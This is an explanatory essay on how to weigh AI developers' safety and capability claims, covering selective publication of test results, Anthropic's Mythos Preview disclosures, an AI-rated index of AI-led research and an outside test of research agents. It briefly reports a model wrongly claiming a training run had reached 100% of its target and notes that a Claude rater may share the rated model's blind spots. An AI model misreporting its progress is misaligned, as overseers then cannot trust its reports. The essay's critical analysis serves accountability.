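A finding that goes against its author's interests usually deserves less suspicion. OpenAI delayed parts of the release of GPT-6 Astra because it concluded that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its conclusion that Astra was below Critical in biology let it avoid similar delays. The biology finding may be just as accurate, but it needs more independent support.

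In the invented test, a single alarming result puts the chance of danger at about 94%. But readers may know that the developer ran three independent set-ups and would have published a reassuring result from any of them. In that case, an alarming report means that all three results were alarming, and the chance of danger is above 99.9%.

But alarming results can also be good publicity. If a developer ran three set-ups and published the most alarming result, the chance of danger would be about 87% instead of 94%. Some journalists were wary when Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported the company's explanation but added "Whatever the truth of this claim". The reporter's caution doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

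Such cases are hard to settle by guessing at motives. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, at least for a time, which its own safety policy didn't require, but it also got a great deal of attention. The claim about the model's hacking skills doesn't depend much on Anthropic's motives. Software maintainers can test the flaws the model found, and the UK institute's results support the claim that the model can carry out long attacks, at least on a simulated network.

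Companies' admissions of error are also fairly credible. In the risk report, Anthropic writes that it found mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. But this admission doesn't support the conclusion that the remaining risk is very low. If anything, it slightly weakens that conclusion, because some of the mistakes were in the processes that produced the evidence.

### AI-led research by two measures

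In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. The company disclosed that it had used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

Two months earlier, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had published an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

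The two findings can both be true because they concern different things. Anthropic's index covers everyday work at one company, where employees can choose suitable tasks and correct mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could take an open question to a result an expert would accept. Similarly, a junior engineer might lead a quarter of a team's tasks and still be unable to write a good paper alone.

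The index has the advantage of covering real work over several months. Its main weakness is that the rater is a Claude model, which may share the blind spots of the Claude model whose work it is rating. In one session recorded in the Mythos Preview system card, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had reached 100% of the target. A rater that made the same mistake would count an unfinished job as complete. Anthropic's experience with early claims about Mythos Preview also suggests that people can overestimate how much of the work a model led until they look at the details.

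A high figure may impress investors but also strengthen the case for regulation, so it is unclear which result Anthropic would prefer. Outsiders could learn more from an independent check of the ratings. If people outside the company rated a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, their disagreement with Claude would give a rough error rate.

The outside test is also limited, because two papers can't show how agents perform across AI research, and the original authors may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Their judgement is still valuable because they knew the problems well and had no reason to flatter the agents. The two case studies are probably better evidence than the 26% figure on the narrower question of whether AI can do open-ended research unaided, even though the index covers far more work.

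### What should count as evidence

People who agree about the facts of a test may still disagree about whether it is evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay posted in the online effective altruism community, argues that policy should rely only on results that have withstood scrutiny and replication. The essay applies this standard mostly to predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon, which it argues against. Under this standard, a study doesn't need peer review before publication, but it must hold up when other researchers criticise it, repeat it and build on it.

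The best argument for such a high bar is that people can easily produce weak evidence for any conclusion. When the author's city considers a railway, supporters and opponents can each adjust the assumptions in the budget forecast until they get the result they want, and ordinary citizens can't find the faults. A developer that chooses its own questions, prompts and danger thresholds has similar freedom. The author also objects to using evidence about one thing to support a claim about another, such as citing METR's software tasks to predict progress in unrelated work. Funding a poorly supported cause also leaves less money for causes with proven benefits.

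Requiring replication rules out reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. Nobody outside Anthropic has replicated its finding that Mythos Preview is below the threshold for automated research. A government that ignored unreplicated warnings but accepted unreplicated reassurances would be applying the standard inconsistently. Waiting for replication can also benefit whoever profits from the current situation, as when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to resist regulation.

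A commenter on the essay argued instead that all informative results are evidence and that people should weight them by quality. Medical researchers use animal experiments even though these don't reproduce human disease exactly, and many peer-reviewed findings have failed to replicate. The commenter's best point is that keeping the current policy is also a decision, and it isn't evidence-based either if rigorous evidence doesn't exist yet. Decision-makers can shrink uncertain estimates towards a more cautious figure instead of ignoring them, and they can gather better information. The commenter suggested, for example, requiring outside audits of companies that train very large models.

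This is closer to how careful people make decisions, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. As the invented test shows, that depends partly on how many results the developer didn't publish. If the developers all used the same weak benchmark, five reassuring system cards may also be much weaker evidence than five independent evaluations.

When evidence is hidden, Vishwarupe and colleagues would narrow the claim to what qualified outsiders can check. They use Mythos Preview as an example because Anthropic was about as open as any developer has been. The company published a system card and a risk report, and outside bodies produced their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report, many capability tests relied on its internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims.

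The advantage of their approach is that a company that chooses secrecy bears the consequences, even if it has good reasons. Anthropic says it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets. The drawback is that the public evidence for a claim can be much weaker than the private evidence. Outside reviewers who saw the unpublished details about Mythos Preview may reasonably be more confident than the public.

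These standards lead to different judgments of Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview doesn't cross the company's threshold for automated research. Someone who requires replication would say that the public has no evidence for the claim yet. Someone who weighs all the available evidence would count the staff survey, the examples of the model's mistakes and the outside test as modest support, but discount them because the explanation for the faster progress is secret. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule, Anthropic could report what its staff had observed, but could use the secret explanation to support the claim only if qualified outsiders had reviewed that explanation.

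Weighing all the evidence seems the most sensible approach to a release decision, because someone has to decide before replication is possible. The narrower wording is better for the company's public claims, since readers can't correct for tests and details they never see. Replication is a reasonable requirement for general claims that will guide many decisions, such as the claim that a written virology test predicts what a novice can do in a laboratory. The novice trial begins to test that claim, and another team could repeat it with newer models and enough participants to detect a doubling of the odds.
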